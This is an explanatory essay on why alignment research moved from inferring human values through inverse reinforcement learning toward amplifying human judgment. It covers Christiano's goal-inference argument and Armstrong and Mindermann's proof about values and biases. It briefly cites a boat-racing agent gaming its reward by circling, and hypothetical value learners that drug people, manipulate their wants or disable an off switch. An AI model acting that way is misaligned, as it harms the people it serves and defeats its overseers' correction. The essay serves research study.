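# Why AI alignment research turned from inferring human values to amplifying human judgment

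## Learning what people want from what they do

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. One of its early plans was value learning, which meant inferring what people want from evidence, above all their behavior, and building a machine that pursues it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also proposed several of the alternatives, described the plan in three steps: observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to make the world better according to those preferences, asking clarifying questions along the way. The plan appealed to researchers partly because they could start at once on systems that watch people do ordinary tasks and then help, and could study each difficulty in a concrete form as it arose. From the mid-2010s, part of the field moved to another plan, which trains AI systems on the judgments of an overseer (a person,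 or a person with AI assistance) and then tries to improve the overseer's judgment.

### Why not write the objective down?

Value learning grew out of reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each state or action is. The machine tries actions and gradually learns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that earns as much reward as possible over time. In chess, the reward function fits in one line, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs trained with this reward by playing many games against themselves came to beat the best human players, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recall in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences.

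Few tasks come with such a scoreboard. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cite a reinforcement learning agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, and it never finished the course because it found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles. Armstrong and Mindermann expected such failures to become more frequent and more serious as agents outperform people, act too fast for constant oversight and take on work like planning cities.

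Writing a reward function can be hard even for a familiar task. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver balances speed, following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a preference for not changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could supply the weights, even though they knew how to drive. In practice, engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the behavior looked right. The driver's objective can be stated in English (Abbeel and Ng suggest "personal happiness"), but a learning algorithm needs it as a function of the states it encounters, such as positions on the road.

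### From behavior back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started instead with behavior, which they assumed to be optimal, and looked for a reward function that the behavior maximizes. They wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to explain what a person or an animal is trying to achieve, and to give an artificial agent a reward function with which to act well in the same domain.

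Many reward functions fit any given behavior. One that is zero everywhere fits all behavior, since it makes every policy equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* addressed this with a heuristic, favoring among the candidates a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

Abbeel and Ng found that the ambiguity does no harm for some purposes. They described each state by a list of features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and assumed that the driver's true reward was a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights $w$. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the list of feature totals the policy accumulates on average over a drive, with later moments counting for less. If the learner's totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, their values differ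 by at most $\epsilon$ for any weights of length 1 or less. The algorithm finds weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until no weights make the expert better than all of these policies by more than $\epsilon$.

The resulting policy is about as good as the expert's by the expert's own standards, but the algorithm may not learn what those standards are. Abbeel and Ng say plainly that it need not recover the true reward function. The policy also isn't guaranteed to be better than the expert's, which is a serious limit for anyone who hoped that machines would drive, or govern, better than people do.

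### Copying a person and inferring a goal

A simpler way to learn from an expert is to record what the expert did in each state and train a model to do the same. This method, called imitation, does not assume that the expert had a goal, but it works poorly when circumstances change. For example, a car that replays an expert's path down the highway will run into traffic that was not there the first time.

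Armstrong and Mindermann say that learning a reward function, rather than imitating humans, is useful when the agent must outperform humans, transfer to new environments or be interpretable. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment on transfer, in which Fu and colleagues compared two ways of learning from demonstrations using a simulated four-legged "ant". When the experimenters disabled two of the ant's legs, the policy learned by imitation failed completely. An agent that used a learned reward function worked out a new, crawling gait, because its goal still applied even though the old movements no longer worked.

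A reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly may still be the wrong one to use in a new environment, because two reward functions can produce identical behavior in one environment and different behavior in another. Fu and colleagues' proof that their method finds the right one relies on restrictive conditions, including that an action's effects are never random and that the reward depends only on the state. Observing the same agent in a second, sufficiently different environment can also resolve much of the ambiguity, provided that the agent chooses in the way the analyst assumes.

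### The Boltzmann formula

People do not behave optimally, and a method that assumes they do breaks on the first slip. IRL researchers therefore soon added an error model, an assumption about how a person's choices depart from what the person values. The most common is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random noise and no systematic bias. In symbols, the probability of choosing option $a$ is

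$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, r(b))},$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward of $a$ and the sum runs over all the options. In tasks with many steps, the long-run value of an action takes the place of its immediate reward. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. At zero the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person always picks the best option.

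Suppose someone chooses between A and B many times and picks A 75% of the time. Dividing one probability by the other removes the sum and leaves

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3 = \exp\big(\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big),$$

so the gap in reward is $\ln 3 / \beta$. With $\beta = 1$ that is about 1.10. With $\beta = 2$ it is half as much, about 0.55: a more careful chooser needs a smaller difference in value to pick A three times out of four. The choices fix only the product of $\beta$ and the gap, and the analyst has to get $\beta$ from somewhere else.

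This matters when a learner combines evidence of different quality, such as clumsy demonstrations and considered answers to questions. It hardly matters for a single kind of choice, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) found that setting $\beta$ too high is especially harmful, because the learner then treats mistakes as preferences. It also reports that a noise model with a learned $\beta$ can approximate many known systematic biases, which supports using the formula. But a lower $\beta$ only shrinks the inferred gap. If a bias leads someone to pick the worse option most of the time, every positive value of $\beta$ makes that option look better.

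The formula doesn't explain why the person ever picks B. Rawat and Rust show that two research traditions arrived at the same formula but explain these choices differently. Economists derive it for people who always take their best option but have reasons the analyst cannot see, such as B being closer that day. Bayesian IRL, a method from 2007, treats picks of B as failures to optimize. With $\beta = 1$ again and the reward of B set at 0, A is worth 1.10 on average. If the picks of B were mistakes, the person averages about 0.82 per choice, and a machine that always picks A would do better, at 1.10. If the person had good hidden reasons for picking B, they average $\ln 4$, about 1.39, under the economists' version of the formula, and the same machine would do worse than the person. Both cases produce the same record of 75 and 25. Christiano's argument that goal inference needs a model of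 human mistakes addresses this ambiguity.

The formula became the default anyway. It is easy to compute, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives it a principled defense, deriving it as the description that makes the fewest additional assumptions about a person who settles for results within some margin of the best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the formula is useful but argues that inferring human values accurately will take richer models of limited rationality.

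### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How good the error model has to be depends on what the machine will do with the values it infers. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguished two kinds of value learning. Ambitious value learning aims to infer values good enough to guide a system that optimizes the world. If its user died tomorrow, the system could go on pursuing the user's goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. Narrow value learning aims to infer the preferences involved in a particular task, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without introducing new ones. A narrow learner may correct errors that the user would recognize as errors, but it does not adopt wildly different short-term goals on the assumption that they serve the user's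 deeper values.

Narrow value learning has worked. Rawat and Rust report that an early Boltzmann-type method, fitted to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in held-out test data. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved the team's measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. In these tasks, people act roughly rationally, and a simple noise model describes their mistakes well enough. Christiano thought the approach could work for driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

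The ambitious project must handle questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, as well as situations nobody has yet faced. Christiano doubted that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of these cases. He also acknowledged an objection to the narrow approach: a sufficiently capable machine will make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will want to use them, but correcting small mistakes won't produce such plans.

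He answered that narrow value learning might achieve more than it seems to. Some short-term goals are very general, like staying in effective control of one's AI systems or understanding better what one wants, and a machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue them. People working with AI assistants might also form and carry out sophisticated plans even if each assistant helped only with its immediate task. And a system could help a person deliberate with fewer errors, so that one could define a good outcome as one the person would judge good after that deliberation. This last suggestion relies on the person's improved judgment rather than their past behavior. He admitted that nobody yet understood well how narrow value learning related to the control of superintelligent systems.

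### Learning from comparisons, and a timeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) falls between the two plans. People look at two outputs from a model, such as two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs so that the ones people prefer tend to score higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs that score well. Training the reward model requires an error model, because people disagree with one another and with themselves, and the standard choice is of the Boltzmann type. For pairs of options, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, and a 75% preference for one answer again means a gap of $\ln 3 / \beta$ between the two scores. *Mitigating Cognitive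 Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that developers ordinarily fix $\beta$ at one value for all the feedback, and proposes varying it so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

RLHF is therefore still a way of inferring a reward function, though from people's verdicts on a machine's work and no longer from how they live or drive. The turn from values to judgments was partial in other ways too. Work on value inference continued throughout, and the main alternative appeared before the critics had completed their case:

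- 2000: Ng and Russell define inverse reinforcement learning.
- 2004: Abbeel and Ng use it to match an expert's performance.
- 2014: Christiano proposes approval-directed agents, which take the action they predict their overseer would rate highest.
- 2015: Christiano argues that goal inference needs a model of human mistakes. Evans and colleagues publish methods that infer a person's preferences and particular biases together.
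- 2016: Researchers at Berkeley formulate assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose reward function it does not know.
- 2017: Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior, even with a preference for simple explanations, does not separate values from biases. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train agents on human comparisons.
- 2018: Researchers at OpenAI publish iterated amplification, which builds a stronger overseer out of a person and AI assistants, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.
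- 2025: Google DeepMind researchers publish MONA, a training method that uses an overseer's approval of each step in place of rewards for distant results.
- 2026: *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends value inference to people who are still finding out what they like, on the assumption that their estimates of their own rewards approach the truth over time.

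## The argument that goal inference needs a model of human mistakes

Christiano set out his doubts about ambitious value learning in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on his blog about AI control. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), a paper on inferring goals and biases together, dates the essay to 2015. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, later reposted it with a note by Rohin Shah, who worked on value learning. In the discussion there, Christiano recalled that he had written the essay six months before he distinguished ambitious from narrow value learning. By "goal inference" he meant value learning, and he had assumed the ambitious aim of building a system that does much better than people do.

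He thought the plan was a particularly promising approach to AI safety. But it assumes that researchers can model a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values that person imperfectly pursues, and he called this assumption optimistic.

### The easy goal inference problem

To examine the assumption by itself, Christiano removed every practical obstacle by imagining that researchers have unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to get from this table to "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. The answer need not be exact or be a reward function.

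Nobody could build such a table. Even if a person could receive only one of two signals each second, the first minute would take more than a billion billion rows. The table is useful to the argument because it contains all the behavioral data there could ever be, including how the person would answer any question, even after thinking about it for a year. If researchers cannot find the person's values with the table, more observation and faster computers will not help.

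Christiano thought the problem was wide open, and still very hard even for an imaginary person who makes simple decisions in a toy world. He cared about such an unrealistic case because he expected ordinary AI progress to produce a rough version of the table, in the form of systems that predict people fairly well and match the performance of experts. He wanted to know what else AI safety would need, and ordinary progress might not supply the step from behavior to values.

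### Why accurate prediction is not enough

A system with the table could do whatever the person would do in each situation. It would decide exactly as well as the person, though it might work faster and cost less. A perfect model of a chess grandmaster, for example, would also make the grandmaster's blunders. Imitation would be enough for many jobs, but Christiano was concerned with decisions that have to be better than any available expert's, because they are part of the promise of AI and, in his view, also where AI is hardest to control.

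To beat the grandmaster it learns from, a system has to discard some of the grandmaster's moves and keep others. The rules of chess determine who won, so a program can find the bad moves without knowing anything about the player. No such rules determine whether a person has planned a career or a city well, so in inverse reinforcement learning the machine has to use a model of human error to determine which behavior to correct and which to preserve. Christiano called the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

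Researchers cannot choose a model of human error the way they choose most other models, by holding back some data and keeping the model that predicts it best. That method works if the aim is to predict what somebody will do. But *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* says that one can explain any particular behavior either by adding a term to the reward function or by adding a bias to the way the person plans. Someone who takes the long way home may like the walk or may not know about the shortcut. Further observation may settle that case, for instance if the person sees a map and changes route. But if two accounts agree about everything the person would ever do, they score the same on every test of prediction, even if one treats as a mistake what the other treats as a preference.

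The remaining option is to write the error model by hand. The models available in 2015 were simple. Some added random error to the observations of the expert or to sensor readings, and others used the Boltzmann formula. Christiano objected that human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with random error added. He doubted that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. If researchers did find a principled account of what the brain is optimizing, he thought it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what people want a machine to help them achieve. He therefore expected that describing human imperfections would be no easier than describing human behavior completely.

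Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with Shah, said that a designer must either assume that people achieve their goals optimally, which is false, or program in the exact way they fall short, which nobody knows.

Christiano's essay concludes that value learning needs a new idea about human mistakes, and that data, computing power and better prediction will not provide it. He did not claim that value learning is impossible, and he allowed that inverse reinforcement learning in simple domains might be a building block for something larger.

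### A video tonight or sleep tomorrow

A small example shows how two error models can lead a machine to do opposite things. Late in the evening, a person can watch another video, worth 4 tonight, or go to bed and be well rested, worth 7 tomorrow. The person discounts whatever is delayed, dividing each value by one plus the delay in days:

$$\text{video: } \frac{4}{1+0} = 4, \qquad \text{sleep: } \frac{7}{1+1} = 3.5.$$

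So tonight the video wins. Had the person chosen a day ahead, both rewards would have been one day further off:

$$\text{video: } \frac{4}{1+1} = 2, \qquad \text{sleep: } \frac{7}{1+2} \approx 2.33.$$

Now sleep wins. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and it produces people who sincerely plan an early night and then stay up.

If the person also chooses with some noise, following the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ applied to the discounted values, they will watch the video on about 62% of evenings. A machine that copies the person will play the video about as often.

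Given only the evening choices, a learner that assumes random noise will infer that the video is worth about 0.5 more than sleep and that the early nights are mistakes. A learner that assumes present bias, a systematic pull toward whatever is immediate, can infer instead that sleep is worth 3 more than the video and that the discounting is the mistake. Both match the observed 62% exactly, but the first learner will start a video every evening and the second will lock the screen at bedtime.

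More data can show that the first learner is wrong. If the person's values are steady and the rest is noise, they should choose the video just as often when they decide a day ahead. But they would choose it only about 42% of the time, and a hundred choices of each kind would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Adding an ordinary discount to the noise model doesn't fix this. If each day of delay multiplies every value by the same factor, deciding a day ahead shrinks the gap in value between the video and sleep, but the video still has the higher value.

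But the new data also fit an explanation other than present bias. The person may be better off relaxing in the evening, and the mistake may lie in the earlier plan, which they made without properly anticipating how much they would want to unwind. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested roughly this explanation, attributing such reversals to the effort it takes to think about what one's future self will want.

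| Account of the person | Video chosen tonight | Video chosen a day ahead | Help the account supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady values, random noise | 62% | 62% | Start the video |
| Present bias: the evening choice is the mistake | 62% | 42% | Lock the screen |
| Poor foresight: the earlier plan is the mistake | 62% | 42% | Start the video |

The last two accounts can use the same formula for what the person does at every delay. They differ only over which number in the formula measures the person's good, so observing more of the person's choices can't show which account is right. If the person wakes up tired and wishes they had gone to bed, a defender of the foresight account can reply that by then the pleasure of the video is over but the tiredness isn't. It is also possible that the person made no mistake and their values change over the day, in which case a helper has to weigh one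 set of values against the other.

Most people would side with sleep here, and they may well be right, but their judgment comes from outside the record of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's later proof addresses the hope that a preference for simple explanations could decide between the two accounts by ruling out the foresight account as more contrived.

### Does anyone hold the plan?

Some value learning researchers thought the argument described a plan nobody held. In a discussion of the forum post *IRL in general environments*, one of them said he had written a sequence of posts partly to tell people that the field did not expect to get "the one true utility function" by running inverse reinforcement learning, and was not even investigating that. Another participant answered that Stuart Russell, the co-inventor of inverse reinforcement learning, still gave this impression in articles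 and interviews. Christiano himself had noted in his Arbital post that most practitioners did not treat the ambitious problem even as a long-term research goal. This limits whom the argument refutes, but it does not provide a way to infer values from behavior. Anyone who wants a machine to improve on human decisions still has to find such a way or do without it.

### Better science of the mind

Cognitive science may supply the missing model of human mistakes. People routinely infer each other's goals, even from failed attempts, so usable assumptions about mistakes must exist. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to give a machine the same ability. They modeled an agent as a planner with limited resources that revises its plans as it goes, and inferred its goals from its actions step by step. Their method outperformed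 versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and identified the goal even when the agent failed or had to backtrack.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) compared a model of this type with human judgment. Participants watched an agent move through puzzles with locked doors and gems, and at each point they picked the gem or gems it was most likely trying to reach. The model, which allowed for mistakes in both planning and action, matched their answers better overall than the Boltzmann model. On the puzzles in which the agent made mistakes in action, the model did slightly worse than models with action noise alone.

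These results are evidence against Christiano's pessimism about writing down useful error models. They are weaker evidence against his claim that predictive accuracy cannot select such a model, because the agent in the puzzles always wants a gem and the only uncertainty is which gem. The second study also uses the judgments of human onlookers as its standard. That may be sensible, but it builds in common opinion about what counts as a mistake, and people agree least on the questions where the ambitious project would need that opinion.

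One commenter on Christiano's essay proposed a more general rule, which is to assume that people pursue their goals as well as their limited computing power allows. Suppose someone who has declined to shoot off their own foot must then say whether a very distant digit of pi is even, and will lose a foot if they are wrong. They answer incorrectly. A learner that assumes perfect rationality will infer that people want to lose a foot when the question is about mathematics, while one that allows for limited computation will infer that the question was too hard. The rule handles this case well but does little to explain the video, since the person on the sofa can do the arithmetic. Another commenter observed that the "magic" in the proposal was in its starting assumptions about which goals and which kinds of limited planner are likely, and that the open problem was to replace this magic with something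 definite.

Christiano had considered whether cognitive science would solve the problem, but he thought it more likely that researchers would learn that the question was not well defined.

Inspecting the brain is a more radical proposal, because it uses evidence that the table leaves out. Two people could behave identically in every situation and still differ inside. One might have a desire that they never act on or admit to, and a scan might find it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioral from mechanistic ways of attributing goals, either of which could apply to humans. It points out that with either method, researchers begin by asserting that an agent is best modeled as a node in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on one another. Researchers who inspect the brain therefore still have to choose a model first.

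Brain data could still settle some disputes about mistakes. If a scan showed that the person taking the long way home didn't know about the shortcut, their route would no longer look like a preference. Scans would probably help less with conflicts within a person, as in the sleep example. Suppose a scan revealed one process that responds to immediate pleasure and another that tracks long-term plans, and that the first controls what the person does in the evening. The researcher would still have to judge whether the first is an impulse and the second a value, which is what the scan was meant to reveal.

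### Small tasks and open options

The reply from narrow domains weakens the conclusion more, and Christiano accepted much of it, since simple error models do work for tasks like driving a route. In his later defense of narrow value learning, he argued that where people's preferences are inconsistent or incomplete, they will be happy with a system that does at least as well as a human and makes only changes they would reliably recognize as improvements. The system can also keep collecting data and asking questions as circumstances change, so it doesn't need to extrapolate from today's choices to a radically different future.

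Narrow learning works when the errors are simple or the user's judgment of them is stable, but even a small task may meet neither condition. Choosing a bedtime is a narrow decision, yet the noise model fails on it because the error is systematic. Correcting only what the user would recognize as an error doesn't solve the problem either, because the person recognizes the late video as an error a day ahead but not when pressing play.

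In a related suggestion, a commenter on the essay proposed modeling only the values that bear on catastrophic or disempowering actions. The commenter agreed with Christiano that modeling all human mistakes is about as hard as modeling all human values. But a machine with a fairly simple model of a few human limitations might avoid the great majority of the risk, even if it could not tell whether someone would want a new city to be more like New York or more like Jakarta. If so, the argument matters much less for safety, though it still applies to the hope of building machines that plan cities better than people can. The commenter called the idea plausible but offered no evidence that such a simple model exists.

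Another reply is that when a preference is unclear, the AI should protect the person's ability to choose, even if the person will predictably be somewhat less satisfied. This is also useful in practice, because a machine that keeps options open will do less damage when its model of human mistakes is wrong, and the person can correct it later.

Taylor and colleagues (2016) discussed value learning proposals in which a system is careful around its operators because it is unsure what its goal should be and believes that the operators know. They pointed out that such a system stays careful only while it is unsure. If designers set up the learning slightly wrong and the system became confident that people ultimately value the sensation of pleasure, it might try to acquire resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

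The sleep example has a milder version of the same failure. After a thousand evenings, a learner that assumes random noise will estimate that the person prefers the video by about 0.5, with a margin of error of roughly 0.13. The preference will appear clear because the data never test the learner's mistaken assumption about noise.

Protecting options also requires deciding which options matter. Suppose the person set a screen lock a day ahead and wants it off at bedtime. Keeping the lock on restricts what they can do tonight, while taking it off removes their power to commit themselves in advance. A rule to preserve choice doesn't settle whether to protect tonight's freedom or the earlier commitment. The reply is strongest when the stakes are larger, because the answer may be more obvious, as it presumably is when the choice is whether a machine should disable its own off switch.

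### Asking people

Asking people questions provides information that their ordinary behavior rarely does. Christiano's description of value learning includes clarifying questions, and another commenter on the essay expected feedback to help because people are more precise about their mistakes when they reflect than when they act. But Evans noted, in slides for a talk on learning preferences, that people act on preferences they cannot report quantitatively, as when they drive or plan a vacation in detail.

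Asking the person adds nothing in the easy goal inference problem, since the table already holds their answer to every question. If a machine treats the answers as further evidence about underlying values, it needs an error model for them too, because people misremember, flatter themselves and say different things at different hours. The person in the example will probably want the screen locked if asked a day ahead, but the video if asked at bedtime.

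A machine can also treat what a person would say under good conditions as the standard itself, and stop looking for values behind it. One commenter imagined giving people more and more information about the results of their actions, and more and more time to think, while an AI learned to predict where their judgments were heading. Nobody would then have to catalog every human mistake. Christiano similarly suggested deliberation with fewer errors. He thought a system could remove the errors by understanding the person's short-term aims while they deliberate, without knowing their deepest values. He also imagined giving the person a great deal of time, a large community of advisers and automated tools.

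This reply weakens the argument more than any of the others, because it drops the step that Christiano could not see how to make. But somebody must decide how long the person should think, what they should read and whom they should consult, and the table of behavior doesn't settle those questions either. People do have some practice with such decisions. They let a jury hear both sides before it votes, and they put off signing a contract until they have slept.

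## A proof that behavior and simplicity do not separate values from biases

When Rohin Shah reposted Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, he raised the idea that a machine might learn how people go wrong even if nobody can write it down. The machine would look for the simplest combination of values and biases that explains what a person does. Shah summed up the post's answer as "Not without more assumptions." Armstrong and Mindermann gave the full argument at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, in a paper on Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

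### Planners, rewards and a cake eater

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, rewards range from −1 to 1, and a planner $p$ connects the person's reward function $R$ to their policy $\pi$. The planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes everything about how the person turns wants into actions, from skill and foresight to forgetfulness and bias. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's policy if

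$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The learner already knows the whole policy, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ makes the two compatible, meaning that $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

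Suppose a canteen offers cake and salad every day and one customer always takes cake. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Account of the customer | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Cake |
| Anti-rational salad-lover | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Salad |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Picks cake regardless of reward | Either |

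All three accounts predict cake at every future lunch. The second sounds absurd in this extreme form, but milder versions are common. Many people who eat cake every day say they would rather eat salad, and for some of them that is true.

The difficulty arises even for a simple agent. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outside observer gives a signal, then press a second button until the next signal, and so on. The agent might want the first button pressed and be thrown off by the signal, it might want the second button pressed, or its wants might change with each signal.

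### What a wrong guess can cost

A machine that can't determine which account is right might look for a safe compromise. To show how little a compromise can achieve, Armstrong and Mindermann used a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The theorem applies to machines whose reward signal may be faulty, and it concerns regret, the gap between the most reward a machine could have earned and what it did earn.

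Suppose the machine chooses the customer's lunch for two days, and each lunch is worth 1 if the customer likes it and −1 if not. The best possible total is 2 and the worst is −2, so regret can reach 4. If the machine serves cake twice, its regret is 0 for a cake-lover and 4 for a salad-lover. If it serves cake one day and salad the other, its regret is 2 for either customer.

No plan can guarantee less than 2. If a plan earns $v$ from a cake-lover, it earns $-v$ from a salad-lover, whose rewards have the opposite signs. The two regrets are $2 - v$ and $2 + v$, which always add up to 4, so the larger is at least 2. The same reasoning works in any environment and gives, for every policy $\pi$ the machine might follow,

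$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\, R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever the machine does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum regret that any policy could have.

The bound assumes that every reward function is still a candidate. Everitt and colleagues did not find their version surprising, because if any fault in the signal is possible, the signal has no connection to the true reward. They imagined a robot that gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited its sensor, but the robot can't rule out that the shower is good and that its reading for baking cakes is the faulty one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that a similar bound holds for smaller sets of candidates. In its two-state example, either state might be the one with the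 true reward, and the best a machine can do is alternate between them and lose half the attainable value.

The bound also applies only to the worst case. A machine that assigns a 99% probability to the customer liking cake will serve cake twice, with an expected regret of 0.04, which seems sensible. But that probability can't come from the customer's behavior, which fits the other accounts equally well.

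A machine that can influence people faces a further problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a company might show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that they really like the product. The sales would also fit the explanation that the advertisements overrode people's judgment. If a machine gives even a small probability to manipulated choices showing what people really like, it may expect to do better by pushing people toward wants that are easy to satisfy. Even a machine that knew an irrational person's true reward function and maximized it would gain by taking decisions away from them, because the formalism does not account for self-determination.

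### Why the simplest explanation can be a silly one

So far the argument resembles other "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learner with no assumptions can't do well in general. A preference for simple hypotheses usually gets around these theorems, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it isn't enough to separate values from biases.

The proof uses description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, as its measure of simplicity. This is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A menu that reads "cake" for a thousand days has a short description because a program can print the word in a loop, whereas a program for a menu of a thousand random dishes has to list them all.

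This measure need not count against the account on which the customer wants nothing, because that account doesn't have to list what the customer would do in every situation. Such a list would be enormous for a real person, while a few values and biases might generate the same behavior compactly. Suppose the shortest program for someone's behavior works out what they value, adds a bias toward comfort in the evening, and returns an action. The account on which the person wants nothing can include this same program, with its output described as blind habit.

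Armstrong and Mindermann use this idea to build three degenerate pairs, meaning pairs that fit the behavior but give no sensible account of the person. Start with the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy $\pi$, which takes one more instruction. A few further instructions turn the policy into any of these:

- A planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything.
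- A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward function $-R_\pi$.

These are the three accounts of the cake eater, extended to a whole life. Loving cake was a sensible explanation for what the person ate at lunch, but applied to a whole life, the same account implies that they want everything they ever do, including typing the wrong password and missing the train. The person never makes a mistake under the first two accounts and makes one at every step under the third.

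Each degenerate pair is longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most the few instructions needed to build it. Suppose, for example, that the shortest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the conversion adds at most 100. If the sensible account of the person takes 1,001,000 bits, every degenerate pair is at least 900 bits shorter. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so it would make each degenerate pair at least $2^{900}$ times as probable as the sensible account.

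### A person's values and their exact opposite

Someone might hope to exclude these three pairs by hand, because they are easy to recognize. A fourth pair is harder to get rid of. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before planning, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The two minus signs cancel, so if $(p, R)$ fits the person's behavior, $(-p, -R)$ does too. The two pairs are about equally long, since a few instructions turn either into the other. If the first describes someone who values their health and friends but is weak-willed in the evening, the second describes someone who wants to be ill and alone but consistently acts against those wants, slightly less so in the evening. A machine that maximized $-R$ would do as much harm as it could.

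It isn't clear which pair has the extra minus signs, so we can't conclude that their added length makes a simplicity prior lean slightly toward $(p, R)$. An instruction to find the largest number is about as long as one to find the smallest, and engineers write some planning programs to maximize rewards and others to minimize costs.

Description length depends on the programming language, which matters more here than usual because one could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest possible code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which converting one pair into another adds at most some small constant $c$ to its length. They leave how small $c$ must be to intuition, and note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

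In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because the wrong hypotheses start to make wrong predictions. Here the hypotheses all make the same predictions about everything the person will ever do, so no observation can change the odds between them. If one language makes the sensible pair ten bits shorter than its opposite, the prior odds are about a thousand to one in its favor, and if another language makes it ten bits longer, the odds reverse.

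### The part that remains a conjecture

Given a reasonable language, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are among the shortest compatible pairs and that the opposite pair is about as short as the original. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a "reasonable" pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, is longer than the degenerate ones. Their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. They point out that anyone who could define a reasonable pair exactly would probably have solved the problem already.

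They argue first that an accurate account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account has to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

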